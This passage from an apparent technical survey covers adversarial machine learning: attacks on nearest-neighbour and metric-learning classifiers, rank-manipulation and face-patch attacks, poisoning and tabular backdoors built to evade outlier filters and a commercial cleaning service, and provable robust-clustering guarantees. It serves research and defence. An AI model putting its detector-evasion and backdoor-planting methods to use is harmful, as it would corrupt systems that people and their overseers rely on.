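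Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in every region of the input space. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 returns the wrong label in a small area around each mislabelled point. More data makes these areas smaller but also puts one closer to any given input. With unlimited data, the classifier is still right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier, but an attacker can change almost any of its answers by moving the input a tiny amount.

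A larger fixed k only delays this. With k = 3, the classifier is wrong wherever at least two of the three nearest points are mislabelled, which happens for about 2.8% of separate groups of three. The proof surrounds the input with many small balls that don't overlap, each containing at least k training points. With enough balls, there will almost certainly be one whose centre's k nearest points all have the first label, and another whose centre's k nearest points all have the second. Whatever label the input has, the classifier gives the other label to one of these two nearby centres. The theorem doesn't apply where the labels are certain, and well inside such regions even a fixed k is robust.

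The problem goes away if k grows fast enough with the data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri showed that when k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), for n points with d features, the vote is close to its expected result in every neighbourhood at once, so the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible classifier. But for MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, this formula gives about 22,700 neighbours (ignoring its constant), which is more than a third of the data.

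They therefore proposed pruning the training set and then using a single neighbour. The algorithm first finds the points that have a reliable label. In the experiments with 2,000 training points, a label counted as reliable only if more than 95% of a point's 157 nearest neighbours shared it. The algorithm keeps a point if its own label matches the reliable one and every training point within a distance r has the same reliable label. It then adds back as many of the other points as it can without leaving two points with different labels within r of each other. This pruning protects against altered inputs, whereas other rules that remove training points are meant to stop poisoning.

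They compared the pruned classifier with an ordinary one and with classifiers that also stored altered copies of the training points under their correct labels. When the attacker knew everything about the classifier, pruning gave the best accuracy at every attack size on an artificial dataset with two features and a shellfish dataset with seven. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, pruning was slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. The theory assumes far more data relative to the number of features than 2,000 images of 784 pixels each provide.

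Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, later showed that a much smaller k can be enough. They dropped the assumption that every input needs protection out to the same distance r, and instead allowed larger protected regions for inputs farther from the other class.

Their ideal classifier gives the more likely label wherever data occur, and elsewhere it uses the label of the closest place where they do. No classifier is more accurate. An equally accurate one may have larger protected regions around some inputs, but not around all of them. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the more likely label changes at 0.5, the protected region around an input at 0.6 extends down only to 0.55, halfway to the boundary.

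A k-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches this ideal on every data distribution if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. If k grows no faster than log n, the classifier fails on some distributions, because the number of separate neighbourhoods increases almost as fast as n and the chance of a wrong majority near the boundary doesn't fall fast enough to offset that increase. For 60,000 images, log n is about 11, but the theorem concerns how k grows with n, so it doesn't show that any particular k above 11 is safe.

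Kernel classifiers, in which every training point votes with a weight that falls with distance, also approach the ideal if the weight falls quickly enough and the range of influence shrinks slowly. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two such classifiers on artificial data with 20% of the labels flipped. With an exponential weight, the share of test points labelled correctly throughout the protected region approached 80%, the best possible. With a weight that falls more slowly, ordinary accuracy was good but robustness did not converge. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail however much data they have, because an attacker can move an input into a cell that never contains any data and so has no meaningful label.

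### Learning a robust distance

The 2018 and 2021 theorems take the distance as given. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked whether metric learning could choose a robust one. Their method, adversarially robust metric learning (ARML), looks for the matrix that maximises the average of the smallest changes:

maximise (1/n) Σ (d(xᵢ, bᵢ) − d(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / (2‖M(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖), where M = GᵀG

The method searches over G because GᵀG cannot give a negative squared distance. Using every pair would be slow, so at each step the method picks aᵢ at random from the ten nearest points in the same class as xᵢ, and bᵢ from the ten nearest in other classes. Multiplying M by a constant leaves the objective unchanged, so the method can't improve its score by inflating all distances.

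They compared ARML with the plain distance and four ordinary methods: neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) and local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA). The table gives error rates with one neighbour, first on clean inputs and then when an attacker can move each input by up to 1 (0.2 for Splice, a set of DNA sequences). On the images, a change of 1 is as large as switching one pixel from black to white.

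| Distance | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3% → 27.4% | 14.5% → 60.6% | 32.0% → 67.7% |
| NCA | 2.5% → 45.2% | 11.6% → 83.4% | 13.0% → 40.4% |
| LMNN | 3.2% → 99.9% | 14.2% → 99.1% | 19.0% → 53.3% |
| ITML | 7.3% → 92.8% | 16.3% → 92.9% | 30.6% → 67.9% |
| LFDA | 15.2% → 100% | 21.1% → 100% | 26.4% → 60.5% |
| ARML | 2.4% → 22.2% | 12.7% → 56.8% | 13.0% → 37.0% |

With one neighbour, an algorithm can find the exact smallest change that alters the prediction for each input, so these are both the certified errors and the errors under the best possible attack. LMNN does badly on the images even though it is designed to keep classes far apart. It separates them in the learned distance, and a larger gap there can come with an easier attack, as happened in the example above when the second coordinate was weighted by 100. On Splice, the plain distance was so inaccurate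 even without an attack that three of the four ordinary methods were more robust than it was.

On most of the six datasets, ARML was much more robust than the ordinary learned distances, but its advantage over the plain distance was often small. On one set of handwritten digits, the error at a radius of 0.2 was 34.4% with ARML and 34.7% with the plain distance. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe ARML as much more robust than all the other methods. Its main benefit is that it improves accuracy on clean inputs, as metric learning is meant to, without the usual loss of robustness.

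With 11 neighbours, the exact calculation takes too long. The certificate then gives an upper limit on the error, and an attack gives a lower one. The attack used only the predicted labels. For changes of up to 1 on MNIST, the limits were:

| Distance | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| NCA | 12.0% | 52.8% |
| LMNN | 33.6% | 100% |
| ARML | 7.7% | 27.6% |

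The gap widens for larger changes. At a radius of 2.5, the attack fooled ARML on 21.3% of images, but the certificate could rule out a successful attack on only 4.9%. The results also don't show whether 11 neighbours are safer than one, because with the plain distance, the exact error for one neighbour was 27.4%, which lies between the two limits for 11.

In the tests with 11 neighbours, NCA had a lower error than ARML on Splice, both on clean inputs (10.3% against 12.8%) and under the smallest attack.

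### Moving items up and down a ranking

Image search systems rarely compare pixels directly. A deep network f turns each image into an embedding, and the system ranks stored images by how close their embeddings are to that of the query. Training usually uses a triplet loss:

[β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)]₊

Here p is an image from the same class as q, n is one from a different class, and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The loss is zero when n is at least β further from q than p is. Learning f this way is called deep metric learning. There is no simple formula for the smallest successful change because f is not linear, but an attacker can follow f's gradient.

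*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that raise or lower an item's rank. It extends *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), which introduced these attacks. In a candidate attack, the attacker alters a stored image, as a seller might do with a product photo. In a query attack, the attacker intercepts and alters the image that a shopper submits.

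An item's rank changes in jumps, so its gradient is no use. To raise an item c for a set of queries, the attacker instead looks for a small change r that minimises

Σ [d(q, c + r) − d(q, x)]₊

over all the queries q and all the other items x. A term is positive only if x is closer to q than the altered item is, so the sum reaches zero when no item ranks ahead of c. Reversing the signs gives the attack that lowers an item.

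The table gives the results of candidate attacks for a single query, with and without a defence described below. A rank of 0% is the top of the list and 100% is the bottom. Items the attack tried to raise started at about 50%, and items it tried to lower started in the top 1%. Each pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or by at most 77 for the two simpler datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. Recall is the share of clean queries whose first result belongs to the right class.

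| Dataset | Recall, undefended / defended | Raised item | Lowered item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% / 98.6% | 3.3% / 33.4% | 69.9% / 7.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 87.6% / 79.4% | 1.0% / 34.7% | 95.0% / 11.3% |
| Birds | 53.9% / 27.5% | 0.0% / 15.5% | 100% / 37.7% |
| Cars | 62.5% / 43.4% | 0.2% / 18.0% | 100% / 32.3% |
| Products | 62.9% / 47.5% | 0.1% / 24.1% | 99.3% / 10.5% |

On the three sets of photographs, the attacker could move an item almost anywhere in an undefended ranking. Raising an item for several unrelated queries was harder, because one image can't be close to all of them. With a pixel limit of 2, an altered car photo rose to 0.5% from the top of the ranking for one query, but only to an average of 26.6% from the top for ten.

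Query attacks were about as strong, but they can make unrelated products appear, which a shopper would notice. When the attacker also had to keep the most relevant results near the top, the attack on MNIST moved an item up the ranking only from 50% to 29.2%, compared with 3.7% without that condition. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes white-box and black-box attacks that change the relative order of chosen items.

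### What adversarial training costs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training did not work for rankings. The altered images were so hard to tell apart that the network collapsed, giving all images nearly the same embedding. A first defence, from 2020, moved each training image's embedding as far as possible in any direction. It avoided the collapse, but recall on the bird photos fell from 53.9% to 8.5%.

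The 2021 defence in the table alters p and n so that their embeddings move towards each other, then trains the network to separate them again. The attack can at most make the two embeddings equal, so the examples never become too hard. This defence worked much better than the first but still lost about half the recall on birds. It also left most search results unprotected. Recall fell to 11.1% on birds and 21.2% on products when the attacker pushed a query's embedding as far as possible from its original position.

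*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) considers embeddings that an analyst will cluster. When embeddings are clustered, an attacker can alter both images in a comparison, whereas in a search against fixed templates the attacker can alter only one. Ke trains three networks, each on a different two thirds of the data, and gives every network altered images meant to fool all three. The networks vote at test time. The table gives recall before and after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8.

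| Training | Birds | Cars | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3% → 7.2% | 51.4% → 5.5% | 61.0% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial | 53.2% → 18.0% | 40.0% → 14.2% | 57.3% → 38.1% |
| Ke's ensemble | 52.8% → 24.0% | 54.7% → 22.8% | 58.7% → 43.2% |

The ensemble lost much less clean recall than the 2021 defence, although the two papers used different networks and attacks. Under attack, the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true bird species fell from 0.57 to 0.38 with the ensemble, and from 0.60 to 0.31 with ordinary training. Ke chose voting partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to use. The lack of a gradient can make a defence look stronger than it is, and the main tests used only ten steps of one attack.

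Metric learning can also make ordinary classifiers more robust. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) found in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* that attacks on a classifier move its internal representation of an image towards those of the wrong class. They added a triplet loss that pulls the altered image towards its own class and away from the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 45.2% with adversarial training alone to 50.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.1% to 86.2%.

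### Finding people across cameras

Person re-identification takes someone seen on one camera and searches for them in images from other cameras. It uses a learned distance because the people it must find are not in the training data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, tested defences on two standard datasets. The table gives the share of searches whose first result showed the right person, before and after the strongest of three attacks, with a pixel limit of 8.

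| Training | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% → 0.2% | 83.8% → 0.0% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 88.2% → 18.1% | 75.3% → 13.6% |
| Best earlier defence | 88.4% → 24.9% | 77.3% → 19.8% |
| New defence | 88.2% → 55.2% | 75.8% → 43.5% |

The new defence adds synthetic images of people who appear rarely in the data, varies the strength of the attacks during training, and trains the network so that a second network can't distinguish the features of clean images from those of altered ones. These additions explain only a small part of the improvement, because the researchers' basic version of adversarial training, without any of them, already reached 52.3% on Market-1501 and 39.3% on DukeMTMC.

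Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also suggest that defences designed for classifiers work less well here because these systems are trained with a classifier on top of the embedding, and the operator later discards that classifier along with any robustness it has learned. To test this, they took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and retrained only its top layer on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, a drop too small to explain why the earlier defences failed.

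A person walking past a camera can't change every pixel of the image, but could wear a printed patch. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network that produces a patch for any person in one step. They pasted the patches onto digital images and measured mean average precision, which is high when all the images of the right person rank near the top. The black-box column shows a transfer test on a network that has a different design from the one they built the patches against but was trained on the same dataset.

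| Patch | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

An inconspicuous patch was therefore much less reliable against an unfamiliar system. Size also mattered, since shrinking the patch to a third of its size left precision at 60%.

Impersonating a chosen person was harder than avoiding recognition. On photographs of celebrities, 27% of attempts passed the similarity threshold for the target, compared with 9% for an earlier attack that used glasses and 5% for one that used a hat. Average similarity to the target rose from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the person actually pictured only fell from 75% to 69%, so a system that reports the closest match would often still have named the right person.

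### Search over general-purpose embeddings

Many search systems now use embeddings from a large pretrained network such as CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests an attacker who alters a query image so that the search no longer finds similar ones, for example to hide where a picture came from. The attack moves the query's embedding as far as possible from its original position:

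maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is scaled to length 1. The attacker needs the network but not the collection it searches, so keeping the stored images secret is no defence.

When the queries were attacked in a search of 15,000 photographs, only a version of CLIP that had been made robust still returned images of the right subject. The evidence is a set of example results, with no success rate. The text attack described earlier instead moved a stored document towards the queries.

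## Does removing outliers first stop poisoning?

An operator who suspects poisoning can run an outlier detector over the training data and delete the points it flags. Some attacks seem vulnerable to this defense. For instance, the feature-selection attack by Xiao and colleagues can put its points anywhere inside a box of permitted values, and nothing in its objective keeps them near real data.

### Strong poison is easy to spot

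Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeated that attack against LASSO on spam emails, credit applications and US House voting records. They mixed two attack points with 40 genuine ones and scored all 42 with four detectors. An isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and the plain distance to the nearest neighbour gave the attack points the highest scores on all three datasets.

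The attack pushes its points to the edge of the box, where they change the fit most. Features such as word counts have no natural maximum, so the attacker has to choose the size of the box. A larger box lets the points do more damage but makes them easier to tell apart from real data.

Frederickson and colleagues built this trade-off into the attacker's objective:

maximise W − φΛ(x_c)

W is the damage, as before. Λ measures how easily a detector would notice the attack point x_c, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about being noticed. One choice for Λ is a power of the distance from x_c to the k-th nearest real point, but it changes abruptly when a different point becomes the k-th nearest, and the search tended to get stuck. The experiments therefore used a Λ that is zero when the nearest real point is within a distance d and infinite otherwise, which keeps the attack point within d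 of a real point.

With d set to 1, the attack points no longer had the highest scores in most cases. To measure how much hiding weakens the attack, Frederickson and colleagues added one attack point to 50 artificial ones. Without a filter, that point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender deleted any point more than 1, 3 or 5 away from its nearest neighbour, the attacker could lower accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% or 93.9% respectively, about a quarter of the drop without a filter.

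Frederickson and colleagues recommend a strict filter in this case, but these figures show almost no benefit from tightening the limit from 5 to 1. A strict filter also deletes genuine data when normal behaviour changes. For the three real datasets, they report outlier scores but not the loss of accuracy, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### Filters trained on trusted data

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested a filter that the attacker can't influence. The defender checks some data by hand, trains one outlier detector per class on it, and deletes new training points that score above a threshold. They tried five detectors, including local outlier factor and the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

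The attack was a version of Xiao and colleagues' attack. On spam, adding 20% poison raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering lowered it to between 11.1% and 13.7%, depending on the detector and threshold. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1%. The best filters reduced it to 7.0%, while the strictest version of local outlier factor left it at 15.5%.

Without a filter, simply giving genuine emails the wrong label did slightly less damage than the other attack, with an error of 18.0% instead of 19.5%. But with the same filter applied to both, it did more damage, with an error of 14.9% instead of 11.6%.

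The trusted sets in these tests were as large as the training sets (200 emails and 800 digits). A defender could have trained on the trusted data alone, probably with errors of about 11% on the emails and 4% on the digits. The filter would be more useful to someone with a small trusted sample and a lot of unchecked data, but Paudice and colleagues did not test that case.

### Filters that learn from the poison

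Many operators have no trusted data, so they fit the filter to the data they want to clean. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five such filters at once in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the model.

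One of the filters uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. A tight group of six points passes this filter even when the group is far from all the real data. Added neighbours similarly hid an anomaly in Bhargava's attack on local outlier factor.

Another filter fits a model to all the data and deletes the points with the largest errors. To get past it, Koh and colleagues choose a "decoy", a model that does badly on the test data but fits most of the training data. They then look for poison points that the decoy fits well and that pull the defender's model towards the decoy. If this works, the poisoned model has small errors on the poison points, so the filter doesn't delete them.

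A filter that removes points too far from the class average is harder to manipulate, because 3% of the data can't move the average far. The attacker therefore keeps the poison just inside the permitted distance.

Grouping the poisoned points weakens the attack little. Koh and colleagues prove that for a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, copies of just two points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes that the region the filter permits for each class is convex and fixed, and it allows fractional copies. Deleting duplicates wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

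The attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. The filters stopped all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. Having to get past the nearest-neighbour filter didn't make the new attacks any less effective. The error-based filter prevented much of the damage when the attacker was wrong about the defender's training method.

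On handwritten 1s and 7s, the same budget had almost no effect. The two digits are easy to separate, so poisoned points probably have to lie far from the real images to do harm, where a filter can catch them. Text has thousands of mostly irrelevant features, which give an attacker more ways to get harmful points past the filter.

The digit classifier also becomes vulnerable when the attacker can add more poison. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) compares an outlier filter fitted to the poisoned data with an ideal filter that knows the clean data. With 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40% despite the fitted filter. With the ideal filter, the estimated maximum error under any attack was 7%.

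### Poisoned rows that look ordinary

Recent attacks also get past detectors on tables that mix numbers with categories. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted a backdoor in such data by altering some training rows and giving them a chosen label. The trained model then gives that label to new rows altered in the same way.

A category such as a person's occupation has no gradient, so the attack first turns each category into a number:

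r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is how often the category occurs and c_max is the count of the most common category. If the most common occupation appears 1,001 times, it becomes 0, and an occupation that appears 501 times becomes 0.5. A small extra amount separates categories with equal counts. The attacker uses gradients to find one shift that works for all rows and adds it to the chosen rows. The attacker then keeps the results within each column's range and turns the numbers back into categories.

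With 2% of the rows poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to 99.6% of triggered rows in a census dataset, depending on the model, and on nearly all triggered rows in a forest cover dataset. Tajalli and colleagues then ran an isolation forest and DBSCAN on the poisoned data. Precision is the share of flagged rows that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned rows that the detector flagged.

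| Data and detector | Poisoned rows caught | Clean rows flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, isolation forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 | 0% | 0% |
| Census, DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Forest cover, isolation forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 | 0% | 0% |
| Forest cover, DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 | 3.3% | 22.8% |

The isolation forest did worse than chance. It flagged the same number of rows as the attacker had poisoned, and picking that many at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest data. The detector scored the poisoned rows as less anomalous than many clean rows.

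DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. On the forest data it did slightly better than chance. (The F1 score there, which combines precision and recall, should be about 0.057, not the printed 0.0143.) Flagging more than half of the clean rows means DBSCAN was badly tuned, so the census result is weak evidence of what it could do with better settings. Tajalli and colleagues don't report running the detectors on each class separately, which Paudice and colleagues did. Doing so might have helped, because a row can look ordinary in the whole table but odd among the rows that share its new label.

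They also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine learning service, which includes automatic data cleaning. The backdoor worked on at least 97% of triggered rows in all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

Malware detectors have a similar problem. The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) uses valid Windows programs whose features are close to those of normal training files. Most of the filters and other defences in that study are designed to detect poison that looks abnormal, and in most combinations of detector and defence, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did without a defence.

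### Defences that make the model worse

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and who tries to

maximise αL − (1 − α)R

where L is the model's error on clean data, R is the risk of detection, and α sets the balance between them. The attack rescales L and R so that neither dominates. For a single point that lies a distance e above or below the clean regression line, R is proportional to (e² − σ²)², where σ is the typical error of the clean data. The risk is therefore lowest at a distance σ from the line, where there are plenty of genuine points but the poison can still pull on the fit.

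The tests used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, stealthier attacks did less damage, as Frederickson and colleagues had found. The defences included TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points it fits best; Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors; and SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients. When the attacker put most of the weight on stealth (α = 0.1), most of these defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some of them helped only if less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

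A small example shows how a filter can backfire. Suppose the true relationship is y = x, every clean point is at (1, 1), and the attacker puts points at (3, 0). The model is a line through the origin, fitted to ten points in total.

| Poisoned points | Fitted slope | Error on clean points | Error on poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

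With one or two poisoned points, a filter that deletes the largest errors removes the poison. With three, the line moves so far that the clean points have the larger errors. Deleting the three worst points then removes clean data, and the slope falls further, to 0.13. In the study's own artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the number of points to remove.

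In the tests on real data, the defences that remove a preset number of points deleted 40% of all points. When only 5% are poisoned, these defences have to discard a lot of good data, which may explain part of the harm at low levels of poison.

The study proposes a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. It uses Bayesian regression to give each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. It then deletes points that are too many standard deviations from the mean. Poison that disagrees with the clean data increases the standard deviation, so BayesClean accepts a wider range of values instead of deleting a fixed share of the points. It beat most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including under stealthy attacks.

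However, in the experiments it deleted everything more than half a standard deviation from the mean, which is about 62% of a clean dataset if errors follow a bell curve. A defender with little data, or little reason to expect an attack, might not accept that loss. (The printed rule instead compares |y| with |μ + 0.5s|, which may be a mistake.)

### What a small trusted sample adds

The same study tested DUTI, a method that looks for the training points most responsible for errors on a trusted sample. The sample was about 3% the size of the training set, far smaller than in the tests by Paudice and colleagues. DUTI did well on three of the four datasets but poorly on house prices, where the sample contained eight houses.

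*SAGE* (2026) uses verified examples to clean the training data of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images while deleting between 769 and 995 images, at most 2% of the training set. Meta-Sift, another cleaning method, deleted 1,000 images and found at most about 105 of the poisoned ones. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE deleted were clean. Losing them matters little in a training set of 50,000 images, but a similar loss could matter in a medical study with 200 patients.

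A trusted sample helps only if it is clean. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets points into the sample can also poison the detector.

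## What protection can be proved?

Researchers tested most of the filters in the last section only against attacks they could think of, so a cleverer attack may get past them. A theorem covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tried. Examples of such guarantees are the limits on dragging a centroid detector and the certified radii for learned distances. The theorems for clustering and feature selection differ mainly in what they assume the attacker can do. In some, the attacker can place a few points anywhere. In others, the attacker can shift every point slightly, and in one, the attacker can choose each new point after seeing the latest result.

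### Breakdown points

The oldest guarantees cover attacks that can place a few points anywhere. They use the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. ANTIDOTE's median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of 50%. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* credits the definition for finite datasets to Donoho and Huber. The mean of 101 numbers has the lowest possible breakdown point, 1/101, because changing one number can move the mean anywhere. The median stays within the range of the uncorrupted numbers until the attacker controls 51 of the 101. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values before averaging falls in between, because breaking it takes eleven corrupted values.

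The centres in k-means are means, so they are just as fragile. With k = 2, the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 form two obvious clusters. If an attacker adds a point beyond about 25, the sum of squared distances is lowest when that point has its own cluster and the six real points share the other. The attacker can then move the added point's centre arbitrarily far by moving the point.

### Trimmed k-means

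Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues proposed trimmed k-means in 1997. As *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) describes it, the algorithm runs k-means, discards a set percentage of the points furthest from their centres, recomputes the centres from the remaining points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose the attacker's point is at 1,000 and the method may discard one of the seven points. The best solution discards 1,000 and leaves a sum of squares of 4, but the algorithm can miss it. If it starts from the ordinary k-means solution, which has a centre on 1,000, the points furthest from their centres are 0 and 12. The algorithm discards one of those and ends with a sum of 110.8. The breakdown theorems describe the best solution, which the algorithm is not guaranteed to find, so analysts need to try many starting positions.

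Discarding more points doesn't always give more protection. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) studies a family of methods that includes trimmed k-means. If the discarded fraction is small enough relative to the smallest cluster, the breakdown point equals that fraction. Otherwise it can be lower. For example, suppose there are two clusters, each with all its points at a single location, and the smaller holds 10% of the real data. Discarding 8% of all points gives a breakdown point of 8%, but discarding 9.5% lowers it to 5%. This is because when 5% of the points are bad, the small cluster makes up 9.5% of the total, so the method can discard the whole cluster and move its centre to the bad points without increasing the clustering error.

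The clusters also have to be far apart, a condition that *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (2013) attributes to García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999) and Hennig (2008). If two clusters are close together, a few added points can merge them, which frees a centre to follow the outliers. Every useful breakdown result for a fixed number of clusters therefore assumes compact, well-separated clusters. *A robust method for cluster analysis* proves a similar limit for another trimming method. The fraction of bad points that its cluster means are sure to withstand on every possible dataset shrinks to zero as the data grow, so a better guarantee requires a separation condition. An operator has to judge whether that condition holds using data that may already contain the attacker's points.

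Even where the conditions hold, a high breakdown point guarantees only that the centres stay bounded. The spill-over attacks on k-means work without moving the centres arbitrarily far. Bridge points mainly threaten single-linkage and DBSCAN, which have no centres, and none of the theorems in this section covers those two algorithms.

### Removing isolated points first

*Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (Jiang and Zhou, May 2026) replaces the repeated trimming with a single step. The goal is the same as in trimmed k-means, which is to discard z points and place k centres so that the sum of squared distances from the remaining points to their nearest centres is as small as possible. Fast algorithms for this problem usually discard more than z points or use more than k centres. Algorithms that stay within both limits are slow, and the best of them guarantees a sum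 at most about 53 times the minimum.

Jiang and Zhou assume that every cluster in the best solution has at least cz points, for some c above 1. Their method measures each point's distance to its K-th nearest neighbour, where K = (c + 1)z/2, and removes the z points with the largest distances. Ordinary k-means can then run on the rest. They prove that the lowest possible sum for the remaining points is at most Φ times the minimum for the original problem. With s = (c − 1)/2,

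Φ = (1 + √s)² x² / s

where x is the solution above 1 of

[(1 + √s)² x² − s](x − 1)² − 2x + 1 = 0

For c = 3, s is 1 and x is 1.5, so Φ = 4 × 2.25 = 9. If z is 20, every cluster needs at least 60 points, and the method uses the 40th-nearest neighbour.

The proof for c = 3 considers the two mistakes the method can make. Let T be the smallest neighbour distance among the removed points. If the method removes a real point, at most 2z points lie closer to it than T. Its cluster has at least 3z points, so at least z of them are T or more away. The cluster is therefore spread out, and the best solution also has a large sum. If the method keeps an outlier, at least 2z points lie within T of it, and at least z of those are real. The outlier is then either close to a real cluster or near real points that are far from their centres. In both cases, the best solution's sum limits the harm.

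This also explains why K has to grow with the number of outliers. Koh and colleagues got past a filter based on the fifth-nearest neighbour by placing six points together. That fails here because z attack points can't supply 2z neighbours. Jiang and Zhou noticed a similar weakness in methods that add up the distances to all K nearest neighbours, since outliers that are close together lower each other's totals. Their second version skips the nearest z neighbours and adds up the distances to the rest, up to the cz-th. The table gives Φ for both versions.

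| Smallest cluster | One neighbour | Sum over neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2z | 14.30 | 9 |
| 3z | 9 | 5.98 |
| 5z | 5.98 | 4.21 |
| 10z | 3.99 | 2.96 |

These factors assume that the k-means step finds the best clustering. The popular k-means++ guarantees only that the sum is, on average, at most 8(ln k + 2) times the minimum, which is about 34 times for ten clusters. Multiplying this by a Φ of 9 gives a worst-case factor of about 310.

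The theorem holds wherever the outliers are placed, as long as there are at most z of them and the clusters are large enough. The size condition can be hard to meet. In the 2013 malware test by Biggio and colleagues, 475 programs formed about nine clusters and the attacker added up to 25 points. With c = 3 and z = 25, every cluster would need at least 75 programs, but the average cluster had about 53.

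The guarantee also limits only the sum of squares, so the clusters can still change. In the example with the added point at 1,000, the best sum is 4, so a factor of 9 allows at most 36. The wrong answer has a sum of 110.8, so the theorem rules it out. But if the real values were 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the best sum would still be 4. Merging the clusters and discarding 0 would then give a sum of only 17.2, which the theorem would allow.

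Jiang and Zhou tested the method on four datasets, two of which had random points added as outliers. On five million particle-physics records with widely scattered outliers, the one-neighbour version had an average sum about 8% lower than a leading rival's and took 13 seconds instead of 89. On network connection records, its best run was slightly better than the rival's, but its average was 21% worse. Setting K to 2, 5 or 10 on those records raised the average sum by a further 9% to 15%, which is less than the variation between runs. No test included an attacker who placed the outliers deliberately.

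### Small shifts of every point

Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, published a different kind of guarantee in April 2026. Their method prepares for data in which every point may have moved a little. It measures the change with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that points have to move to turn one dataset into another. All distributions within a distance r of the data form a ball, and the method chooses the centres that

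minimise the largest average squared distance to the nearest centre, over every distribution in the ball

If the true distribution lies in the ball, this largest average is an upper limit on the average for the true population.

Searching the whole ball directly would be impossible, so Malik and colleagues replace the limit r with a price γ, which an imaginary adversary pays for each unit of squared distance moved. Each point x then gets shares π₁, …, π_k in the k clusters. The shares add up to 1 and minimise

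Σ πⱼ‖x − μⱼ‖² + ‖x − m‖² / (γ − 1)

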